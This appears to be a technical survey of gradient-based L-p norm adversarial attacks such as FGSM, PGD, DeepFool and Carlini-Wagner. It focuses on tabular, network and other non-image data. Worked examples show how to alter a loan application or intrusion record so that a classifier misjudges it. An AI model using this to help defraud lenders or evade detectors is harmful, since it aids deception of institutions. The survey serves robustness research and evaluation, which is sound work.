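# Gradient-based L-p norm attacks on classifiers beyond natural images: methods, validity constraints and measured success

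## Classifiers, adversarial examples and data that are not natural images

An L-p norm attack makes a machine-learning classifier err by changing its input slightly. The attacker chooses the change using the classifier's gradient, which shows how its error responds to each number in the input, and limits the size of the change using an L-p norm, a mathematical measure of distance. Researchers developed the method mainly on photographs, where people hardly notice a small change to the pixels. Classifiers also sort loan applications, network connections, programs, sentences and heart recordings, and most of these obey rules that pixels do not. A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, but the same kind of change may produce an application for a loan that no bank could grant or a program that no longer runs.

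### A classifier and one loan application

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A bank might use one to accept or reject loan applications. Suppose an applicant has a job, earns 30,000 euros a year and asks to borrow 12,000 euros, to be repaid over 40 months at 300 euros a month (ignoring interest). The bank uses one-hot encoding for employment, with two columns, "employed" and "unemployed", and puts a one in the column that applies and a zero in the other. It divides every other figure by the largest value it allows for that figure, so that all six features lie between 0 and 1.

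| Feature | Original figure | Largest allowed | Feature value | Gradient of the loss | Value after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €30,000 | €100,000 | 0.30 | +1.80 | 0.33 |
| Loan amount | €12,000 | €40,000 | 0.30 | −1.35 | 0.26 |
| Term | 40 months | 80 months | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Monthly instalment | €300 | €1,000 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| Employed | yes | | 1 | +0.45 | 1 |
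| Unemployed | no | | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier computes the score 0.4 − 4 × income + 3 × loan amount + term + 2 × instalment − employed + unemployed, and rejects the application when the score is above zero. This applicant scores 0.2, which the logistic function converts to a 55% probability of "reject". Suppose also that "reject" is the correct label because the applicant would not repay.

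The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, here −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. A developer trains the classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. The rate for income is +1.80, so increasing that feature by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.018.

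The score changes fastest with income and loan amount, so the attacker reports 3,000 euros more income and asks for 1,600 euros less. The score falls to −0.04 and the classifier accepts. If the applicant would also fail to repay the smaller loan, the altered record is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list three definitions of an adversarial example. The classifier's answer on the altered input must differ from its answer on the original, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the altered input. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is usually right and a small change does not affect the true label. The second condition matters more for loans than for photographs, because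 a small change to tabular data can alter the true label. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one attribute differs, but the bank would now be right to reject the application.

### Four ways to measure a change

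The attack on the loan application adds the list (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0, 0, 0) to the feature vector. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula for the size of such a list, which is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values after each is raised to the power p.

With p = 1, the formula adds up the changes, so the L1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. With p = 2, it gives the straight-line distance, so the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the size of the largest change, so the L-infinity norm is 0.04. The L0 norm, which the formula doesn't cover, counts the features that changed, here 2.

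An attacker's budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. The norm determines how the attacker can distribute that change across features. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04, the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, whereas an L0 budget of 2 allows changes of any size to at most two features.

The results also depend on units. In euros, the largest single change is the 3,000 added to income, but after rescaling, it is the 0.04 subtracted from the loan. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for such attacks, removes this dependence by dividing each feature by the width of its allowed range, as the bank does here.

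### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has full access to the model and can compute the gradient column of the table exactly. A black-box attacker can only submit applications and observe the answers. Some black-box attacks try many candidate inputs and keep the better ones, while others train a copy of the model and use the copy's gradient.

For each target model, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a small neural network to reproduce the probabilities that the target returns, so the attacker never needs the target's gradient. The attack then runs 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on this copy. Each step follows the copy's gradient and then moves the input back inside the budget. Finally, the attack feeds the altered inputs to the real target.

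*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that even a "black-box" attacker has some knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who knows nothing about the kind of features it uses cannot choose changes that affect them. For example, adding dead code to a program does not help it evade a detector that only analyzes the program's behavior as it runs.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the attack makes the classifier mislabel. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two add up to 100% only if the attacker starts with only those inputs that the classifier originally got right.

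Published studies calculate an attack's success rate in at least two ways. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 loan applications correctly, and an attack turns 200 of those 800 into errors while the 200 original errors stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 60%, but the success rate is 25% if only the 800 are counted and 40% if every error among the 1,000 is counted. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also take in images and text, excludes inputs that were already wrong so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) divides all errors after the attack by all inputs, which would give an attack that does nothing a 20% success rate in the loan example.

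Ideally, robust accuracy would measure how many inputs stay correctly classified under every permitted change, but *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing this exactly is in general intractable. Researchers instead report the accuracy that remains after a particular attack. This is only an upper bound on the true value, so a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

Outside images, how an attack treats invalid inputs can matter more than any of this. A valid input could arise from a real object and obeys the rules of its data. The adversarial loan application is invalid because its 40 instalments of 300 euros come to 12,000 euros, while the loan is now 10,400 euros. This is easy to repair because an instalment of 260 euros makes the total match the loan, and the classifier still accepts the application. An attack that ignored the rules could succeed with a far smaller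 L-infinity budget, 0.017, by changing all six numbers at once. The resulting application would be invalid, with values of 1.017 for employed and −0.017 for unemployed.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, tested plain PGD on two neural networks. The attack made one network misclassify 22.2% of loan requests and the other misclassify 100% of records of botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers). None of the altered records obeyed the rules of its dataset, so the success rate on valid inputs was zero for both. This does not show that the networks were safe, because a search-based attack by the same team found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the loan requests and all of the botnet records.

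In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used black-box attacks to test a network-intrusion detector built from decision trees, which have no gradient. One attack designed for images changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records when it ignored the rules for valid values, and on 42.9% when a final step restored valid values. Without that step, columns that may hold only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739. A targeted version made the detector label every malicious record as harmless, but its success rate fell from 100% to 0.14% when discounted for unrealistic records.

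Counting invalid inputs as successes exaggerates what an attacker can do, but discarding them exaggerates how safe the classifier is if the attack was not designed to produce valid ones. On the team's robustness scale of 0 to 100, the detector scored 73 in the worst case against attacks that ignored the rules, because discarding invalid inputs removed nearly all of their successes. It scored 13 against attacks suited to tables.

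Validity is also a matter of degree. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) multiplies the success rate by the share of adversarial records that are not statistical outliers, so records that are possible but unusual lower the score. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* states that it enforces no rules about fixed features, data types or relations between columns, so its success rates may include records that break such rules.

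### What the method takes from photographs

A pixel's brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, with steps fine enough to treat as continuous, so a small move along the gradient lands on or very near a valid value. All pixels share that range, so one budget means the same thing everywhere in the picture, and each pixel can change independently of the others. To keep the result valid, the attacker only has to clip values that leave the range. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts this with tables, where continuous, whole-number and categorical features each have their own limits.

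The fourth property is a human viewer. A small L-p norm is useful as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner accepted the norms as reasonable approximations of human perception, though they added that no distance measure is perfect. That justification does not apply to data that nobody looks at. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues made the objection about network traffic in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), and Dyrmishi and colleagues repeated it for tabular data in general in 2025: the norms measure numerical closeness and guarantee nothing about meaning.

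Photographs also have a great many features. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the same images at several resolutions and needed less distortion for a given success rate at higher resolutions. They leave open whether geometry or the design of neural networks causes this. A loan record with six features gives an attacker far fewer small changes to add together.

### How other data differ

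| Data | Continuous values | Common scale | Features change independently | Small changes go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | nearly | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensor signals | nearly | within one channel | mostly | depends on the listener or reader |
| Tables | some columns | no | often not | often no viewer; rules and experts check |
| Text | no | no | no | a reader sees every changed word |
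| Graphs | links are present or absent | each link counts as one | partly | usually no viewer |
| Programs | no | no | no | what counts is whether the program still works |

Sensor signals, such as audio and electrocardiograms, most closely resemble photographs. A recording is a long sequence of measurements on one scale, and an attacker can change each one slightly. However, the ear judges small differences differently from the eye.

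Tabular data differs even more from natural images because it mixes types and units, and contains features the attacker cannot change and features that depend on one another. Sheatsley and colleagues observe that, in network records, an attacker cannot control a packet's round-trip time, and certain services run only over certain protocols.

Text and graphs are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts. The gradient can still indicate which change would help, but the attacker must then replace a whole word, or add or remove a whole link, such as one between two accounts in a social network. Distance is measured by the number of edits, but even one edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

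Before a classifier processes a program, a procedure called the feature mapping turns the program into a feature vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that this mapping usually cannot be inverted for software. An attacker may therefore know exactly which vector would fool the detector but have no program that produces it.

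### Early history

Biggio and Roli trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Non-linear classifiers seemed safer. In 2013, researchers who had built a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear version succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files.

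That attack was not designed for non-linear models. In the same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient instead. The detectors it attacked counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a PDF file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. An L1 budget limited it to 50 added keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. A non-linear support vector machine, which scores a file by its similarity to training examples, was harder to evade. Neural networks were harder still, because their score was so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction. Adding a term that pulled the file towards the keyword counts of legitimate files let the attack continue. Attackers with only a copy of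 the model, trained on 100 files, did almost as well as those with full access. According to Biggio and Roli, the developers of the supposedly robust detector later used the method to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same effect while studying what image networks learn. They searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would give a picture a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in range. For every network and picture they tried, they found changes that were hard to see, although they had expected visible ones. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples", and many of these also fooled networks trained on different pictures. Ordinary training still gave no protection in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), where a model trained this way classified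 none of 10,000 test inputs correctly under PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

Research then shifted to photographs and returned to tabular data late. Dyrmishi and colleagues date the first attack on tabular inputs to 2018, against intrusion detectors. They credit the first general treatment to Ballet and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that definitions made for images do not carry over. Ballet and colleagues proposed their own gradient attack but conceded that gradient methods struggle with discrete features. By early 2025, the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 attacks on tabular models. Nineteen of them used gradients, and 13 of those were adapted from attacks first written for images.

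## How an attack computes a small change from the gradient

An attacker who has the gradient can either fix a budget ε and look for the change δ that raises the loss most while its norm stays within ε, or look for the smallest δ that changes the label. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, calls these bounded and unbounded attacks. A bounded attack measures robust accuracy at one budget, while an unbounded attack finds each input's distance to an error, and these distances give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

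Both problems have exact solutions when the classifier's score is linear. Most gradient attacks treat a neural network as linear over a short distance, apply the linear solution, then check or correct the result.

### The best change to a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 wants to raise it. Changing any input by (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) adds 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ to its score.

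Under an L-infinity budget, each feature can move by up to 0.2 regardless of the others. The attacker therefore moves every feature by the full 0.2, up if its weight is positive and down if negative, and gains 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.90.

An L2 budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change. For a given length, a change raises the score most when it points in the same direction as the list of weights, so each feature moves in proportion to its weight. The weights have length √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 3.20, so a change of length 0.2 raises the score by 0.2 × 3.20 = 0.64.

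Under an L1 budget, the sizes of the changes must add up to at most 0.2. A change of 0.01 gains 0.03 on the first feature, 0.01 on the second and 0.005 on the third. The attacker therefore changes only the first feature, by the full 0.2, and gains 0.60.

| Norm | Best change with a budget of 0.2 | Rise in the score | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.90 | all, by equal amounts |
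| L2 | (0.187, −0.062, 0.031) | 0.64 | all, in proportion to their weights |
| L1 | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.60 | one |

Under an L0 budget, the best choice also depends on how far each feature can still move within its permitted range.

The gaps between the norms widen with the number of features. With 784 weights of size 1 and a budget of 0.1, the score rises by 78.4 under L-infinity, 2.8 under L2 and 0.1 under L1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the L-infinity case to explain that images are easy to attack because many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the score.

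### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. Close to an input x, the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus the sum of each feature's change times its gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the L-infinity solution to this approximation:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

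The attacker runs the classifier once to get the loss, runs it backwards once to get the gradient, keeps only the gradient's signs, and moves every feature by ε. This attack changed all six numbers in the loan application by 0.017. Dividing the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs gives the L2 version, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as "Fast Gradient L2".

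Logistic regression has a linear score, so FGSM finds the exact change within the budget that increases the loss most. In a 2014 test with a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, it made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Later measurements gave mixed evidence for this. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. The path between them was also less linear than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner found in 2016 that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly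 between an image and the adversarial example their attack found. These results are compatible because a score can change almost linearly along a path that crosses many small pieces. They suggest that the gradient at the original image predicts changes in the score fairly well nearby, but less well at the edge of the budget.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD starts at a random point within the budget and takes small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one and moving in the best direction for the chosen norm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test.

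If a step takes the total change outside the budget, the attack replaces it with the nearest permitted change, called the projection. Suppose the total change has reached (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the budget is 0.2. Under L-infinity, the attacker cuts each entry to at most 0.2 in size, which gives (0.2, −0.2, 0.1). Under L2, the attacker shrinks the whole list until its length is 0.2, which gives (0.160, −0.107, 0.053). Under L1, the attacker reduces the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the sizes add up to 0.2. Here that amount is 0.15, which gives (0.15, −0.05, 0). The L1 projection tends to remove small changes. The attacker must also keep each feature within its range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.

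An attack can fool a classifier more often if it takes more steps and restarts from several random points. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples of handwritten digits and attacked it with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The network classified 95.6% of the images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starting points.

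They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD.

### Choosing the step size during the attack

The conjecture depends on PGD working well, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that it often does not. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few steps, at a value that depends heavily on that size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of steps.

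Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range under L-infinity, so that it can explore. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, damps sudden changes of direction. The attack decides whether to halve the step size at set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not changed at that checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches more finely around it.

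Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack. Using the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

The difference can be far larger on tabular data. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adapted the method to records that must obey rules. Against one credit-scoring network, an earlier attack with a fixed schedule of step sizes left accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 0.2%. The adaptive attack also repaired invalid records at every step and used a second, random starting point, so step size explains only part of the drop.

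### Finding the smallest change

For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary between two labels is the score divided by a norm of the weights. The loan application has a score of 0.2, and the classifier's weights have sizes 4, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The L2 distance to the boundary is 0.2 / √32, or about 0.035, and the L-infinity distance is 0.2 / 12, or about 0.017.

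DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces a neural network with its linear approximation at the current point and computes the smallest change that would reach the boundary. It applies that change, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the current class's score and the rival's by the norm of the difference between their gradients, then moves toward the nearest one. Because this process tends to stop exactly on a boundary, the attack finally enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it.

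DeepFool may not find the smallest change that fools the classifier, because each step is optimal only for an approximation of the classifier at that point. In the 2015 tests, its changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on large photographs. The tests measured size with the L2 norm, which favors DeepFool because FGSM spreads its change over every pixel.

A year later, Carlini and Wagner found smaller changes by a slower route. Their L2 attack minimizes a single quantity:

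(size of the change)² + c × (shortfall)

The shortfall is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit of the label the attacker wants. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Once the attacker's label has the highest logit, the shortfall is zero and the attack only has to reduce the size of the change.

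If the constant c is too small, the attack stays near the original and fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but makes a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1) / 2, which always stays in that range, and adjust w instead.

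The choice of loss mattered more than these details. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best did. The usual loss did badly because its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large to finish it well.

On small color photographs, the attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. In 2025, He et al. still described the attack as state of the art.

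In the L-infinity version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner penalize every change above a threshold, and they lower the threshold by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it. Penalizing the L-infinity norm directly works poorly because its gradient affects only the largest change. Shrinking that change lets the change to another feature grow, and the search alternates between the two.

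### Changing only a few features

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses features one pair at a time. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) start with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's probability changes with each feature. A feature is useful if increasing it raises the probability of the label the attacker wants and lowers the total probability of all other classes. The attack ranks the useful features by multiplying the sizes of these two rates.

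Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack searches for pairs. Suppose one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes at 0.1, while another lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Neither pixel passes alone, but the pair does because together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9. In the main version, the attack sets both pixels to their maximum, recomputes the Jacobian and picks the next pair. It stops when the label changes, when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels, or when it runs out of candidates.

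In 2015, JSMA got handwritten digits misclassified as a chosen wrong label in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change, runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. In their 2016 tests on digits, it changed 16 pixels on average, against 45 to 56 for two versions of JSMA. Researchers have since adapted both PGD and JSMA so that altered records still follow the rules of their data.

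More recent attacks follow the gradient under an L0 budget more directly. A feature's L0 count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature changes, so the count has no useful gradient. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces each feature's count with δ² / (δ² + 0.001), where δ is the change to that feature. A change of 0.3 then counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each step, the attack sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the input fools the classifier and lowers it otherwise.

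*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives the gradient a smaller role. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), can set a fixed number of pixels to any value. The gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of moving a pixel across its whole range, because the change is so large. On nine robust classifiers of small photographs, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28, and on large photographs it was around zero or negative.

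GRS starts by setting randomly chosen pixels to random values. At each step it randomly picks a few new pixels to change and a few changed ones to restore, favoring those that rank highly by gradient. It sets each new pixel to its minimum or maximum value, depending on the sign of the gradient. It then runs the classifier on the result and keeps the new version only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. It avoids proposing the same pixels again until it accepts a change.

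When allowed to change 20 pixels, GRS reduced the nine classifiers' robust accuracy to 3–12%, compared with 19–37% for σ-zero, which seeks the smallest change rather than success within a fixed budget. The check on the actual result was the most important part of GRS, since robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher when GRS accepted every proposal. All these tests used images.

### When the gradient misleads

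Any of these attacks can fail on a classifier that is easy to fool, even when every feature is continuous. One cause is a loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Suppose the bank multiplies its whole scoring formula by 1,000. Every applicant still gets the same decision, and a change of 0.017 per feature still flips the decision on the loan application. But the application's score rises from 0.2 to 200, and the probability of "accept" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

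Defensive distillation, a well-known defense, owed its success to this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use. This makes the logits about 100 times larger, and the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The three attacks they published the same year succeeded on every image. FGSM still failed after the rescaling, and they could not explain why.

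Croce and Hein addressed the scaling problem with a new loss. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant does not change the loss. With this loss, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy on the 43 classifiers from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger drop than the adaptive step size had produced. The loss needs at least three classes, so it does not work on a classifier that only accepts or rejects loans.

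A poorly chosen step size can make an attack miss a nearby adversarial example. Suppose a classifier errs only when an applicant's income feature rises by between 0.03 and 0.07. FGSM with a budget of 0.2 steps past this interval and fails, although a budget of 0.05 would have worked. Steps that are too small may never reach the interval. Mądry and colleagues cite a study that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7 per pixel. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so true accuracy under that budget cannot be far above guessing.

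The loss can also be rough, with a gradient that changes sharply over short distances, or have low peaks where an attack gets stuck. Random restarts help with the peaks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that the loss was rougher under an L0 budget than under the other three norms, and that one-step L0 attacks tended to choose the wrong pixels.

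Training a network against one attack can make the network's gradients misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested two networks trained on adversarial examples from an L0 version of PGD. At best, that attack reduced their robust accuracies to 75% and 81%. A random search that ignored the gradient reduced them to 35% and 61%, and GRS reduced them to 35% and 58%. On both networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be the worse choices.

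For this reason, Croce and Hein combined two forms of Auto-PGD with a third gradient attack and a search-based one. In 2020 they ran the combination on more than 50 published classifiers, and it cut robust accuracy by over 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Combinations still miss some inputs. On small photographs, a similar set of three L0 attacks missed 455 inputs on which GRS fooled the classifiers, though it succeeded on 263 that GRS missed.

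## What an L-p norm measures when features differ in kind

An L-p norm treats a change of 0.05 in one feature as equal to a change of 0.05 in any other. That suits pixels, which share one scale, but in a table the meaning of such a change depends on how the person preparing the data scaled the numbers and encoded the categories.

### Scaling and encoding

Suppose a bank's records contain incomes from 0 to 100,000 euros and ages from 18 to 98, with standard deviations of 20,000 euros and 12 years. The same kind of L-infinity budget then permits very different changes:

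| Scaling | Budget | Largest income change | Largest age change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | €5 | 5 years |
| Divide by the range | 0.05 | €5,000 | 4 years |
| Divide by the range, after one customer with €1,000,000 joins | 0.05 | €50,000 | 4 years |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 0.05 | €1,000 | 7 months |

Under L1 and L2, which combine the changes, the scaling also determines how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another. One year of age counts as much as 1 euro of income without scaling, 1,250 euros when each feature is divided by its original range, and about 1,670 euros when each is divided by its standard deviation.

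*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) standardized 44 continuous loan features before applying a budget, because their ranges differed. Standardization limits the influence of a single extreme customer but makes small changes look large in features that rarely vary. If 1% of customers have one missed payment and the rest have none, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so one missed payment counts as a change of about ten standard deviations.

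Categories have no natural distance between them. With one-hot encoding, a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" changes two columns by 1 each, so its size is 2 in L1, √2 (about 1.41) in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. Changing the purpose of a loan from "new car" to "used car" is the same size in each norm, although it may hardly matter to the bank. In L1 and L2, either switch is as large as raising both income by its full range of 100,000 euros and the loan by its full range of 40,000 euros.

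The distances depend on the encoding. If employment is a single yes-or-no column, changing it gives a distance of 1 in every norm. If the loan purposes are numbered from 1 to 10, the first and last are nine units apart, even if the order is alphabetical. The L0 norm is also affected, but less so, because a change of employment alters one attribute but two one-hot columns.

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that L2 and L-infinity are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a scale. They consider L0 more relevant to tables because altering each attribute may require effort from the attacker.

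### Four aims behind one number

A change with a small norm keeps a photograph's true label, goes unnoticed by a viewer, takes the attacker little effort, and leaves the result looking like an ordinary photograph. In a loan application, a change with a small norm can meet some of these four aims and fail others.

Switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one attribute (an L0 size of 1) but can change the true label. He and colleagues give an example of supposedly minor changes that may also alter the true label. In a German credit record, the loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, its term increases from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from "no default" to "default". A bank could reasonably consider a loan nearly twice as large riskier, so the new prediction may be correct.

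Whether a person notices a changed feature depends on what they check. A loan officer who asks for payslips may catch a small change in income but miss a large change in a field that nobody verifies. The effort needed to make a change also depends on these checks, since an applicant may have to forge a payslip to misreport income but can type in a false hobby without any evidence.

An altered record can also be implausible even when each value is plausible on its own. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a slightly higher income may leave an applicant's risk category unchanged but attract attention if it conflicts with the stated employment or expenses. Such conflicts make a record unlikely rather than impossible, so fixed rules, such as an equation between columns, need separate treatment.

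Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain norm, each aimed at one or two of these purposes.

### Weighting features by what an expert would check

LowProFool, the attack that *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* introduced in 2019, tries to avoid the features that an expert would examine. It looks for a change δ that minimizes

loss for the label the attacker wants + λ × ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

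where v holds one weight per feature, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids heavily weighted features. The weights stand in for an expert's attention. Each is proportional to the size of the correlation between that feature and the label in the data.

Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and the number of pets a weight of 0.1. Changing income by 0.05 gives a weighted norm of 0.04, while changing pets by 0.3 gives 0.03, so the attack favors the larger change to pets. The attack follows the gradient of the formula for a fixed number of steps, clips each feature to its observed range, and keeps the successful version with the smallest weighted norm.

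On four credit datasets, LowProFool fooled neural networks on 86% to 97% of records, while DeepFool fooled them on nearly 100%. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in the plain L2 norm but 20% to 60% smaller in the weighted norm. FGSM succeeded on 0% to 59% of records in these tests but reached about 90% in the 2025 benchmark described below. The 2019 paper's interpretation that FGSM had reached its limits on tabular data therefore does not hold in general.

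The weighted norm favors LowProFool because the attack minimizes that norm, and no expert examined the altered records. Correlation captures only each feature's linear relationship with the label, so the norm cannot detect an unusual combination of values. The experiments dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. On one dataset, the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance from a customer to the most similar other customer, which is hard to call small. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later judged LowProFool by other measures and found its changes more perceptible than those of DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, the other two minimum-change attacks it tested.

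### Giving each feature its own budget

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix. If only its diagonal entries are nonzero, each one sets the room for a single feature, and a larger entry means less room. PGD works as before, except that a change over the limit shrinks until it satisfies the new condition.

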